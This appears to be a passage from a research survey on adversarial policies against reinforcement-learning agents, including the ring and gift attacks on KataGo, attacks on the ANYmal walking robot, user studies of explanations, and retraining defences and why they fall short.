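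Their program translates each game into a sequence of 51 features, such as "the enemy command centre has defenders" or "ground units are attacking". It sorts the games into clusters with similar patterns of events and actions. For each cluster, it tries every formula that fits one of two templates. The first describes a response, in which condition $C$ holds at some time and the agent performs action $A$ for at least a fraction $r$ of the next $d$ steps. The second describes a purpose, in which the agent performs $A$ until goal $G$ is reached. The fraction $r$ matters because a learned agent rarely performs the same action at every step.

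Many formulas are true for uninteresting reasons, so the program compares the agent with the random player. If a formula holds in a fraction $p$ of the agent's games and $q$ of the random player's, with $p$ at least as large as $q$, its score is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

A formula scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it is true in all the agent's games and half of the random ones, and zero if it is equally common in both. The program keeps $p$ and $q$ slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 so that the score stays finite.

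Sequeira and colleagues knew the expert program's rules, so they could check the formulas against them. In one cluster, the best formulas described aircraft attacking the command centre while the ground units stayed still, as the rules prescribe. In another, they described units doing nothing when the command centre had defenders and no aircraft were available. The match is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the researchers having used the same rules to help choose the features.

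The trained agent was harder to describe. It destroyed the command centre in only 13% of games, against 52% for the expert and 4% for the random player. Its four clusters contained 535, 158, 2 and 205 games, and its formulas were less consistent. In one cluster, however, the agent followed a clear plan of capturing the building that supplies aircraft and then attacking with them.

The score also favours rare but distinctive behaviour. In one of the expert's clusters, a formula that held in 2% of games scored 0.29, higher than a condition that held in 22%, because the random player almost never satisfied the formula. For an adversary, the score could rank an odd movement seen in a few games above its usual way of winning.

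Sequeira and colleagues did not study adversaries, but the comparison with a random player would be useful for studying them. "The blocker lies on the ground" would probably score close to zero, because the random blocker falls over too. However, the program can only find formulas made of features that someone has defined, and defining features is much easier for Go than for a body on the floor.

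### Searching for adversaries that are formulas

The methods above explain a policy after training. Another option is to search only for adversaries that are readable from the start. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* uses the term "interpretable safety validation" for testing a self-driving car with a readable algorithm that generates the adversarial behaviour of other road users.

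*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes such behaviour in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous quantities such as speed. A formula might require a pedestrian to walk faster than 1.5 metres per second throughout the first two seconds. Any disturbance that satisfies the formula is an instance of the same attack. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the search for formulas uses genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best formulas found so far.

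The search also favours likely failures, since a crash that requires extremely improbable behaviour matters little in practice. Corso and Kochenderfer tested the approach on a car turning left across oncoming traffic and on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The approach found more failures than a standard sampling method, and the failures it found were more likely.

Here the formula is the adversary, so there is no gap between the adversary and its description. However, the search covers only attacks that a short formula can express. A complicated attack like the one on KataGo might lie outside it, so failing to find an attack would be weak evidence that the car is safe. Comparing the formula's damage with that of an unrestricted neural adversary would show how much the restriction weakens the attack. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal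 Logic Specifications* (2026) continues this line of work with formulas drafted by language models.

Chang (2026), in *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, aims to combine the two approaches and extend interpretable reinforcement learning to continuous tasks such as highway driving. In simulation, an adversary learns to drive irrationally among cars that use adaptive cruise control and a standard lane-changing model called MOBIL. The published abstract reports no results. These victims are a promising choice because both of their driving models follow explicit rules. In simple situations, researchers could derive the most harmful manoeuvre from these rules and compare it with the strategy extracted from the adversary, as Morimoto and Doya did with their pendulum.

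## Tests with people

A human-readable strategy should let a person carry out an attack or counter it, and the direct test is to have people try. In Go, a player copied a learned attack and beat programs that top professionals normally cannot beat. In the closest robotics experiment, volunteers tried to find an attack of their own. Most user studies of explanations concern ordinary agents.

### Copying the ring attack

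The Go adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied records of its games and then played the attack himself, without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that the team had no part in making and that was then the strongest bot on KGS, a public Go server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it.

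He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A professional with a nine-stone advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or computer. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

Pelrine followed the adversary's plan of surrounding a ring of stones that the program forms around a small group. He also had to secure enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring would decide the game.

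In the game against KataGo, the small group was in place by move 36. By move 95, Pelrine had arranged the stones so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. KataGo's mistake in that game was therefore failing to defend the ring, not forming it.

The attack also works without precise play, which makes it much easier for a person to use than a strategy that needs perfect timing. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement at move 141 had many gaps. The bot could easily have saved its ring by making it safe from inside or by capturing key stones, but it did neither.

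With only fifteen games, the true win rate could be as low as about 68%. But professionals almost never beat such programs, so even a much lower rate would have been strong evidence that the plan works. Other players have since used ring attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These successes do not show how strong a player must be to use the plan.

### The network and the plan against other programs

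Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary's network against programs it had not faced in training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and those predictions were often wrong. Even these few wins are notable because both programs play at a superhuman level with the settings used.

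People using the plan have beaten both programs too, apparently with less difficulty. This suggests that the plan exploits a weakness shared by several Go programs, while many of the network's moves work only against KataGo. The plan leaves out those moves, so it is more general than the policy it came from.

But Pelrine also contributed skill that the adversary lacks. The adversary loses to novices and ranks at about beginner level, so it has learned the attack but little else about Go. An expert can secure territory, notice when the program is about to defend, and change the plan. The comparison is also rough because Pelrine's win against Leela Zero does not give a win rate to compare with the adversary's 6.1%. Having weaker players follow the written plan would show how much the plan contributes by itself.

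The adversary's losses to amateurs are evidence about whether a person can counter its strategy, which is the other half of readability. In those games, it modeled its human opponents as KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of them would have helped much, since the adversary transfers poorly even between versions of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also say it is easy to tell novices how to defend against ring attacks.

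### Attacks that are harder to copy

After KataGo's developers had trained it on ring positions, Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against it. Pelrine again studied the game records and tried to reproduce the attacks without computer help. He had mixed success:

| Attack | Victim | Positions the victim searched per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring around a large inner group | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
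| Ring with a more intricate shape | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| "Gift" of two stones | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| "Gift" of two stones | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Lost every attempt |
| Ring | Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | Won, the easiest of these attacks |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Pelrine understood this and could easily provoke the error. Without search, the main difficulty was keeping KataGo's lead small enough for the error to change the result.

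The strategy works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that part of the board deeply enough to find what follows. These two requirements conflict when KataGo searches more. The trained adversary still wins 91% of games when KataGo searches 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary can balance KataGo's search across the whole board more precisely than a person can. A person may therefore understand a strategy correctly but be unable to carry it out.

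In Pelrine's one successful game with the intricate ring attack, his final threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have hidden the danger from KataGo. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use such double threats. It may exploit blind spots too subtle for a person to reproduce, or Pelrine may have missed part of its strategy. His win shows that a person can exploit a weakness in KataGo, but it does not confirm that he correctly described how the adversary wins.

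### A contest to topple a robot

Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller of their simulated ANYmal robot. The robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. With joysticks, the volunteers could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis and change its commanded sideways and turning speeds. After learning to operate the system, each volunteer had five minutes to attack the controller, and only three of the 100 made the robot fall.

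To make the comparison fairer, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that did not receive the joint readings, which the volunteers could not see either. They also limited it to five changes per second because people cannot move a joystick much faster.

| Attacker | Average time until the fall (seconds) | Average roll speed in the fall (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|
| First successful volunteer | 4.0 | 1.77 |
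| Second successful volunteer | 5.8 | 1.53 |
| Third successful volunteer | 11.5 | 2.80 |
| Trained adversary | 1.38 | 5.04 |

The contest is good evidence that people rarely find this weakness quickly, even when they know robots well. This matters because engineers often test walking robots by pushing them and judging the response. The contest is weaker evidence about what people could achieve with practice, since the volunteers had five minutes, while the adversary learned from many simulated runs. Shi and colleagues call the contest a first attempt and acknowledge that human performance is hard to evaluate formally.

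The difference in roll speed is also hard to interpret, because Shi and colleagues gave their adversaries extra reward for shaking the robot's body, whereas the volunteers only had to make it fall. The difference may therefore reflect the attackers' different goals as well as their skill.

Nobody then showed volunteers the learned attack and asked them to repeat it. The contest therefore tests whether people can discover an attack, while Pelrine's games test whether a person can learn one from examples. At five changes per second, making the robot fall in 1.38 seconds takes about seven choices of push and command. A person could memorise a sequence that short, but would probably have to start it at the right point in the robot's stride.

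A follow-up could show recordings of the attack to one group of volunteers and give another group the same amount of time to practise. If the first group toppled the robot much more often, people could learn the attack by watching it. If not, the volunteers might have misunderstood the attack or been too slow with the joystick. To find out which, they could write down their strategy for a program to carry out.

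### Predicting what an agent will do

User studies of explanations usually ask people to predict an agent's behaviour. Qian and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree that imitates a MsPacman agent. The participants worked out which action the tree would take in four game states and then rated their trust in it. Qian and colleagues used a similar task for *ReShap*.

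These tasks show whether people can follow a tree, but not whether they understand the agent, because the correct answer is the tree's action even where the agent would act differently. According to the 2025 paper, the tree's features also have no clear meaning, so a participant can answer correctly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar limitation. Its participants watched two simulated rescue agents and chose the next move "according to the explanation", so a clear explanation could still be wrong.

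Towers, Du and colleagues set a harder test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained four MsPacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred participants saw a game state with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

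| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The agent that tried to lose a life is the most relevant to adversaries, because its behaviour looks irrational to anyone who doesn't know its reward. With the video, people gave 45 correct answers out of 100, but in 28 they said it was hunting ghosts and in 21 that it was trying to survive. People did slightly better with the reward forecast, at 50.5%, but this was the only agent with negative rewards, so the minus sign revealed the answer.

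The highlighted images misled people. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Participants were also overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. Observers who feel they understand an adversary after watching its videos therefore have poor evidence that they do. Prediction tests are more informative, and *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that its explanations helped people predict what teams of cooperating agents would do.

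### Finding faults and judging agents under attack

Finding an agent's fault is closer to studying its vulnerability. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students looked for a hidden trigger, such as being in a certain lane next to another car, that made a simulated driving agent switch to different behaviour. Eight could search for clips of the agent by describing situations, and five received a fixed summary. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) report that searching helped people identify the fault, though these groups are very small. They also describe a 2021 study in which non-experts looked for a flaw in a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Examples of altered game states raised the share who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

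Of these user studies, only *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people understand agents under attack. A simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while an adversarial policy replaced some of its actions in risky situations. The 270 participants watched videos of the agent and each received one of three explanations. They then answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

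| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, agent with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of reward and risk at single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph summarising the whole policy | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with the estimates added | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph helped people more than the estimates did, but adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agent. Every group received an explanation, so the results do not show how much people learned from the videos alone. In a study of ordinary agent failures, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compared 37 people who received explanations with 33 who did not.

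Participants could also answer most questions correctly and still misjudge which agent was safer. Those who saw only the estimates answered 74% of the questions correctly for the agent with the most effective safety mechanism, but only 40% of them picked it as safer than the unprotected agent, fewer than expected from guessing.

All the explanations in *xSRL* describe the victim. Participants could answer that the agent had acted in response to an attack, but they did not have to describe or carry out the adversary's strategy, or predict its next move. The study therefore measures how well people understand an attacked agent, and gives little indication of whether they understand the attack.

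Rachum and colleagues propose scoring explanations by how well a broken agent performs after someone has used them to repair it, rather than by people's ratings or predictions. They plan to use a language model in place of a human developer and have no results yet. Their design includes a condition with no explanation, partly because in an earlier benchmark, with a language model in place of the human reader, none of the explanation methods did better than giving no explanation.

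## What repeated attacks show about robustness

Rachum and colleagues propose scoring an explanation by repairing the agent and measuring it again. Researchers already do something similar when they defend a victim against a successful adversary, then train a new adversary against the defended victim, a step called re-attack. The results are easy to misread because a successful new adversary and a failed one support very different conclusions.

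### What a win proves and a loss leaves open

A victim's exploitability is how much worse it does against its worst possible opponent than at equilibrium play. If $J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ is the victim's expected total reward against an adversary $\pi_\alpha$, and $v^*$ is its total at equilibrium, the exploitability is

$$e(\pi_\nu) = v^* - \min_{\pi_\alpha} J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

The minimum in $e(\pi_\nu)$ is taken over all possible adversaries, so the loss caused by any one trained adversary, $v^* - J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$, is at most $e(\pi_\nu)$. A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, but a failed attack gives no upper bound because a better adversary may exist.

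An adversary can miss a player's weakness, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 0.25 points per round on average, which is the player's exploitability. An opponent who always plays rock only breaks even, so a researcher whose adversary had settled on rock would have found no weakness.

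If an opponent has only three possible replies, it is easy to check them all. Wang and colleagues note that exploitability can be calculated exactly in some small games, but Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states. Their ring adversary beat KataGo in 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Equilibrium play wins half the games if the players take each colour equally often, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47.3 percentage points out of a possible 50.

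By the same formula, an adversary that wins 47% of its games gives a negative bound, which is uninformative. Yet it would be remarkable if a program that loses to novices beat KataGo that often. Tseng and colleagues propose other measures that capture this. A system is human-robust if there is no point in its play where a person of ordinary skill could take over for a few decisions and consistently do substantially better. They also measure the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. The computing power used to train any such adversary is an upper bound on this minimum, since another adversary might need less.

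### Failed attacks on a robot that could fall

Shi and colleagues demonstrated how little a failed attack proves by changing the adversary's reward. Besides their full reward (a penalty for every step without a failure, plus bonuses for tilting, shaking and excess torque), they tested four alternatives:

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations until it converged | Robot fell |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
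| Negative of the robot's walking reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty for steps without a failure | 280 | No |
| No bonus for tilting or shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No bonus for overloading the joints | 720 | Yes |

An adversary trained on the negative of the walking reward, the standard zero-sum choice, never toppled the robot. Shi and colleagues explain that a fall scores zero, whereas bad walking brings penalties. For example, if the robot loses 0.1 per step by stumbling and 500 steps remain, the adversary gains 50 by keeping it stumbling and nothing more by toppling it. The adversary may therefore have optimized its reward well, but it failed as a safety test because that reward favored stumbling over falling.

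Both unsuccessful adversaries had converged, so a plateau in the training curve is not evidence that the victim is safe. Someone who tried only these two rewards could easily have reported that the controller was robust.

The choice of attack channel can mislead in the same way. The competition-winning ANYmal controller withstood altered commands, false orientation readings and forces on the feet when each was applied alone, but any two together made the robot fall. In principle, an adversary with two channels is at least as strong as one with either, since it can leave one unused. In practice, it also has more possibilities to search, so a narrow attack may work even if a broad one fails.

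### Retraining the humanoid runner

Gleave and colleagues tried the most obvious defence in You Shall Not Pass, training the runner further against the adversarial blocker. They trained one runner only against the adversary, and another against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. The adversary's win rate fell from 86% to about 10% against both runners. The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against normal blockers. The other lost 57% of games to the normal blocker, up from 47% before retraining.

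They then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, which the first adversary had never touched.

Masking had already shown that the first adversary won by affecting what the runner saw. The retraining seems to have protected the runner against that attack but not against physical contact. A person who knew the masking result might have predicted this, especially since a normal blocker beat the masked runner in 78% of games. But the retraining needed only the adversary itself and used no explanation of the attack. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so tripping would have worked from the start, and no description of the first adversary could have revealed this.

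Testing a defence only against the old adversary would have missed this. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point out that Guo and colleagues, who also retrained victims, did not test them against new adversaries trained against the retrained victims.

### KataGo after training on rings

In Go, a person's description of the attack led directly to a defence. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was under way. They added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, until these games made up a few tenths of a percent of all self-play games.

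The defence worked against the original adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's network from May 2023 beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search. When it searched only 32 positions per move, KataGo won all 50 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days on V100 graphics processors, about half as much as training the original adversary. The updated adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move, and 7 of 40 games when the network searched 100,000. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

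Tseng and colleagues repeated the procedure on later networks and tried two other defences, repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different type of network:

| Victim | Defence | Adversary's win rate, 4,096 positions per move | Adversary's win rate, 65,536 positions per move | Adversary's computing power as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | – | 10% |
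| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring and gift positions | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| New program | Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The adversaries' shares of training compute include all earlier training they built on. The figure for attacking the undefended network is 10% instead of the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of the compute needed to train KataGo.

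At equal search, the adversary's win rate was higher against KataGo's May 2024 network than against its December 2023 network. It rose from 65% to 75% at the lower search setting, and from 27% to 56% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions per move. The headline results fell from 65% to 56% only because the May 2024 test used the higher setting. The later network faced a different adversary, so the increase at equal search does not prove that it was weaker. But another five months of training, including on positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network, did not remove the vulnerability. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed only about 290 GPU-days of training beyond the one that had beaten the May 2023 network.

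### Why the ring description did not fix KataGo

The first ring adversary's strategy, "lure KataGo into a ring and surround it", was a good rough guide to later attacks. Almost every later adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against KataGo also used a ring, with the gift attack as the main exception. But knowing the strategy did not give KataGo a general defence.

One of KataGo's developers explains why in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and racing against other groups or trying to survive alone. The group inside can be dead, alive or undecided. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but they come up often in self-play, and rings rarely do. KataGo therefore learns individual ring positions without learning the general idea. Each adversary finds one or two of the many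 remaining gaps, more or less by chance, and exploits them.

People can use the short description because they can work out the missing details during the game. Tseng and colleagues found that the differences between the ring attacks are subtle to people and barely affect how hard the attacks are for them to defend against. In the main ring attacks, a person can capture the group inside the ring before the ring is lost. The same differences decided many of KataGo's games, though.

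The gift attack, in which the rule against repeating a position stops KataGo from recapturing, has a different cause. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in such positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, and the same shape is usually harmless, so the network has probably learned to ignore the rule. This diagnosis is more specific than any for the rings. It suggests training on the same shape under different repetition rules, so that the network loses games if it ignores the rule.

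### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo would become robust if it trained against enough adversaries in turn. They ran nine rounds, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

In each round of defence, KataGo with a moderate search soon beat the current adversary in more than 95% of games and kept beating all the earlier ones. The attack phases took 18 times as much computing power as the defence phases. The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

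Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that were not part of the nine rounds. One, using 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and the other won 91%. Both failed against deeper search, and the first won only 4% of games at 4,096 positions. So the nine rounds helped mainly by making the attacks depend on KataGo's search being limited. The defence also weakened ordinary play, as the final KataGo lost 66% of games to the network it had started from when both searched 4,096 positions.

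The first of these two adversaries also suggests that the attack depends on where training starts. It began from an early version of the original ring adversary, saved after 227 million training steps. Like that version, it leaves many stones open to immediate capture, and KataGo loses by filling its own last liberty. It probably built on the habits it inherited, so a different starting point might have produced another attack. The gift adversary began from the same early version but trained against another network, and it learned a different attack.

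The last defence, a program built on a vision transformer, was also vulnerable, which ruled out convolution as the sole cause of the ring weakness. The program played at the level of top professionals when it searched 32,768 positions per move, and it beat professionals in two of three games. The original ring adversary, which had not trained against this program, won 2.5% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536. The 467% in the table is large because the new program trained only briefly. The adversary's extra training took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the program.

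Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the problem, because an opponent identical to the player has little reason to explore unusual positions. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

### Training against many opponents at once

If self-play offers too little variety, one remedy is to add opponents. Czempin and Gleave trained a protagonist against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training all the opponents against the fixed protagonist and training the protagonist against all the fixed opponents. Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so training with $n$ opponents takes $n + 1$ times as much computation as self-play for that number of steps.

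They tested the idea in two small games. In one, Laser Tag, two players move on a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Against victims trained by self-play for 25 million steps, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start winning. Adversaries took longer on average to start winning against victims trained with 20 to 80 opponents, and the time increased with the number of opponents. The results were noisy, and some self-play victims were hard to beat while others were easy.

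In the second game, Simple Push, two players move towards landmarks, and only one of them knows which landmark is the real target. The standard attack found no adversary in the original game, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other 50 different signals. The signals don't affect the physics, but they gave the adversary a way to confuse its victim. Population training then stopped the adversaries from doing better than ordinary opponents, and using more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

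In Simple Push, the original victims looked robust until the adversary gained another way to influence them, and the same could happen to the defended victims. Victims can also look robust because the adversary's training failed. In Laser Tag, the adversaries' average performance fell after 20 million steps, so training them for longer would have made the victims look stronger.

The population is also less varied than its size suggests. Eighty opponents with the same training and reward may all neglect the same unusual strategies, as KataGo's self-play neglected rings. Czempin and Gleave cite theoretical results that self-play reaches an equilibrium if each learner eventually finds a best response. A deep reinforcement learning agent may never find one, because it can get stuck or its network may be unable to represent the best policy.

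### A walking controller that resisted new adversaries

In the most successful defence in robotics, Shi and colleagues retrained the competition-winning ANYmal controller in simulation against a learned adversary that could use all three channels. The adversary replaced the usual random disturbances in only 5% of cases, because too many attacks would have made the robot overcautious.

New adversaries failed against the retrained controller even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, although 3 degrees had been enough against the original. This held both in simulation and on the real robot, which an operator also pushed. Ordinary walking hardly changed, as the average error in following the commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 metres per second across four types of terrain.

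This is better evidence than a test against the old adversary, but it still shows only that an attack failed, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of covering all weaknesses. They did not alter the controller's 208 terrain measurements, which they expect to be vulnerable too. A harder test would be to start new adversaries from several earlier ones, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

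The robot may also be easier to defend. Its adversary controls a few quantities within tight physical limits, whereas a Go adversary can create a huge variety of positions. If this explains the difference, extending the attack to the terrain measurements should reproduce some of the difficulties of defending KataGo.

Shi and colleagues trained directly on the adversary's disturbances, so an explanation of the attack added nothing to this defence. An explanation could have helped more in their planted-weakness test, where the robot's symmetry was a clue to the second attack.

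### The smallest force that topples the robot

You can tell little from a robot's falls at one fixed force limit about how close it is to falling at others, so Shi and colleagues also measured the smallest force limit at which an adversary can still topple a controller. They trained three versions of a walking controller: one without random pushes, one with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, and one that took the second version and trained it further against a learned adversary. The adversary attacking each version observed the current force limit and could adapt its pushes to it. The researchers then lowered the limit until the controller stayed upright.

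The controller trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than the one trained without them, and the controller with adversarial training did best on several terrains. Measuring the force a controller can withstand is more useful than recording a single pass or fail, because it compares controllers on a physical scale that engineers understand.

But the smallest force an adversary finds is only an upper limit on the smallest force that can topple the controller. Suppose controller A falls at 40 newtons and controller B at 60. A better adversary might topple A at 35 and B at 30, which would reverse the ranking. Adversarial training makes this more likely, because it may teach a controller to resist the kind of pushes that this type of adversary finds. Attacking the retrained controller again with a new adversary, as Shi and colleagues did, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

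Tests should also report how fast the push can change, so that their force limits can be compared. A 40-newton limit allows much stronger attacks when the push can reverse at every step than when it must stay constant.

### Looking for more than one weakness

A training run usually finds one strategy, so researchers have tried to make the runs differ. Shi and colleagues mention using different random starts, which is simple but gives the researcher no control over what changes, and using different rewards, which gives more control. The adversary that made ANYmal's body hit a front leg had all three bonuses set to zero, so it was rewarded only for ending the episode quickly. The one that overloaded a knee motor had only one bonus, a large one for excess torque.

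The resulting attacks are easy to name because the researchers chose some of them in advance. For example, rewarding excess torque leads to an attack on the joints. This approach may miss weaknesses that nobody thought to reward the adversary for exploiting. Starting from different earlier adversaries, as with KataGo, requires less foresight but gives researchers less control over the outcome.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for a variety of weaknesses without training an adversary. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example found in each of many categories rather than one overall winner, to collect game situations in which the victim plays badly. This produced the list of weaknesses in the football program TiZero. Such a list is often more useful to a developer than one very strong adversary because each entry can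 suggest a separate repair, but the search does not show that the list is complete.

### Guarantees that cover every attack

Only a proof can show that no successful attack exists, however many attempts have failed. In the linear example, the one-dimensional body's displacement follows $x' = cx + w$, where $c$ is 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the controller, and the adversary's push $w$ is at most 1 in size. If the displacement is at most 2 in size, the next one is at most $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. A body that starts at rest therefore never gets beyond 2, so if it falls only beyond 3, no sequence of pushes within the limit can topple it.

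The proof covers only pushes, and a controller with a guarantee against one kind of adversary can still be vulnerable to another. If the adversary instead alters the sensor reading by up to 1, the overcorrecting controller, with a gain of 2, turns this into a push of up to 2. The displacement can then go through 2, −3 and 3.5, so the body falls. The gentler controller, with a gain of 1, keeps the displacement within 2.

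A neural controller would need a similar proof for every state in a region, since testing sample states leaves the states between them unchecked. The computed bounds for neural controllers described earlier are proofs of this kind. Using a controller without a neural network doesn't provide a guarantee by itself. Shi and colleagues also made a simulated Unitree A1 robot fall when it used model predictive control, a conventional method that plans movements with a model of the robot's physics.

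In Go, the closest thing to a provable defence is the passing rule, which prevents losses from an early pass against every opponent, including ones nobody has trained. The rule was possible because the attack had been traced to a single action that could be forbidden, which is not true of the ring weakness.

Other methods aim for low exploitability against all opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly add approximate best responses to a growing population, and DeepNash, which approximates equilibrium play and has worked for the board game Stratego. Neither had been tested against ring attacks when they wrote, and there is no proof of how close an approximate equilibrium is to an exact one. They also suggest updating the victim while an adversary is learning to beat it. Most of these attacks depend on a frozen victim, so this would remove a condition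 they need, but the adversary could then try to influence what the victim learns.

### Go programs and robots in 2025 and 2026

The strongest network on KataGo's training site dates from April 2026 and is much larger than the networks Tseng and colleagues attacked. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they measure ordinary strength, not resistance to adversaries. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that in August 2026 KataGo released a transformer-based network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The attack on the earlier vision transformer is a reason not to assume that the new network handles rings correctly. The win rates from 2023 and 2024 also don't measure how vulnerable the new network is.

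In 2025, KataGo's developers still warned on *Extra Networks*, a page of networks from outside contributors, that Go networks in general are weak in capturing races and with very large groups, and that one very small network may be especially weak there.

The gap between ordinary strength and robustness remains large. In July 2026, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage. He won by securing territory after months of studying the program, and said he could not be confident of doing so consistently. Kellin Pelrine, a much weaker player, had used the ring attack in 2023 to beat a KataGo-based program after giving it nine stones. The programs and conditions differed, but the ring attack clearly far more than made up for the difference in skill between the two players.

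In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as advising chaotic moves that the program follows passively until it is worn down. His remark doesn't establish which programs still lose this way, because it isn't a test. It also describes the strategy poorly, because a player who made chaotic moves without building and surrounding a ring would lose.

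Learned adversaries have become part of training for humanoid robots. *Keep on Going* argues that an adversary that attacks at every step identifies too few vulnerabilities, so its method retrains the controller against one that chooses when to attack. This defence is more targeted than training with random pushes, but finding out whether it works against other attacks requires attacking the retrained controller with new adversaries, including ones that use different channels. Tests with fixed pulls or an operator's pushes, such as those of the 2026 humanoid controller *ADAPT*, cannot replace these attacks, since random and constant pushes missed the weakness that a learned adversary found in ANYmal.
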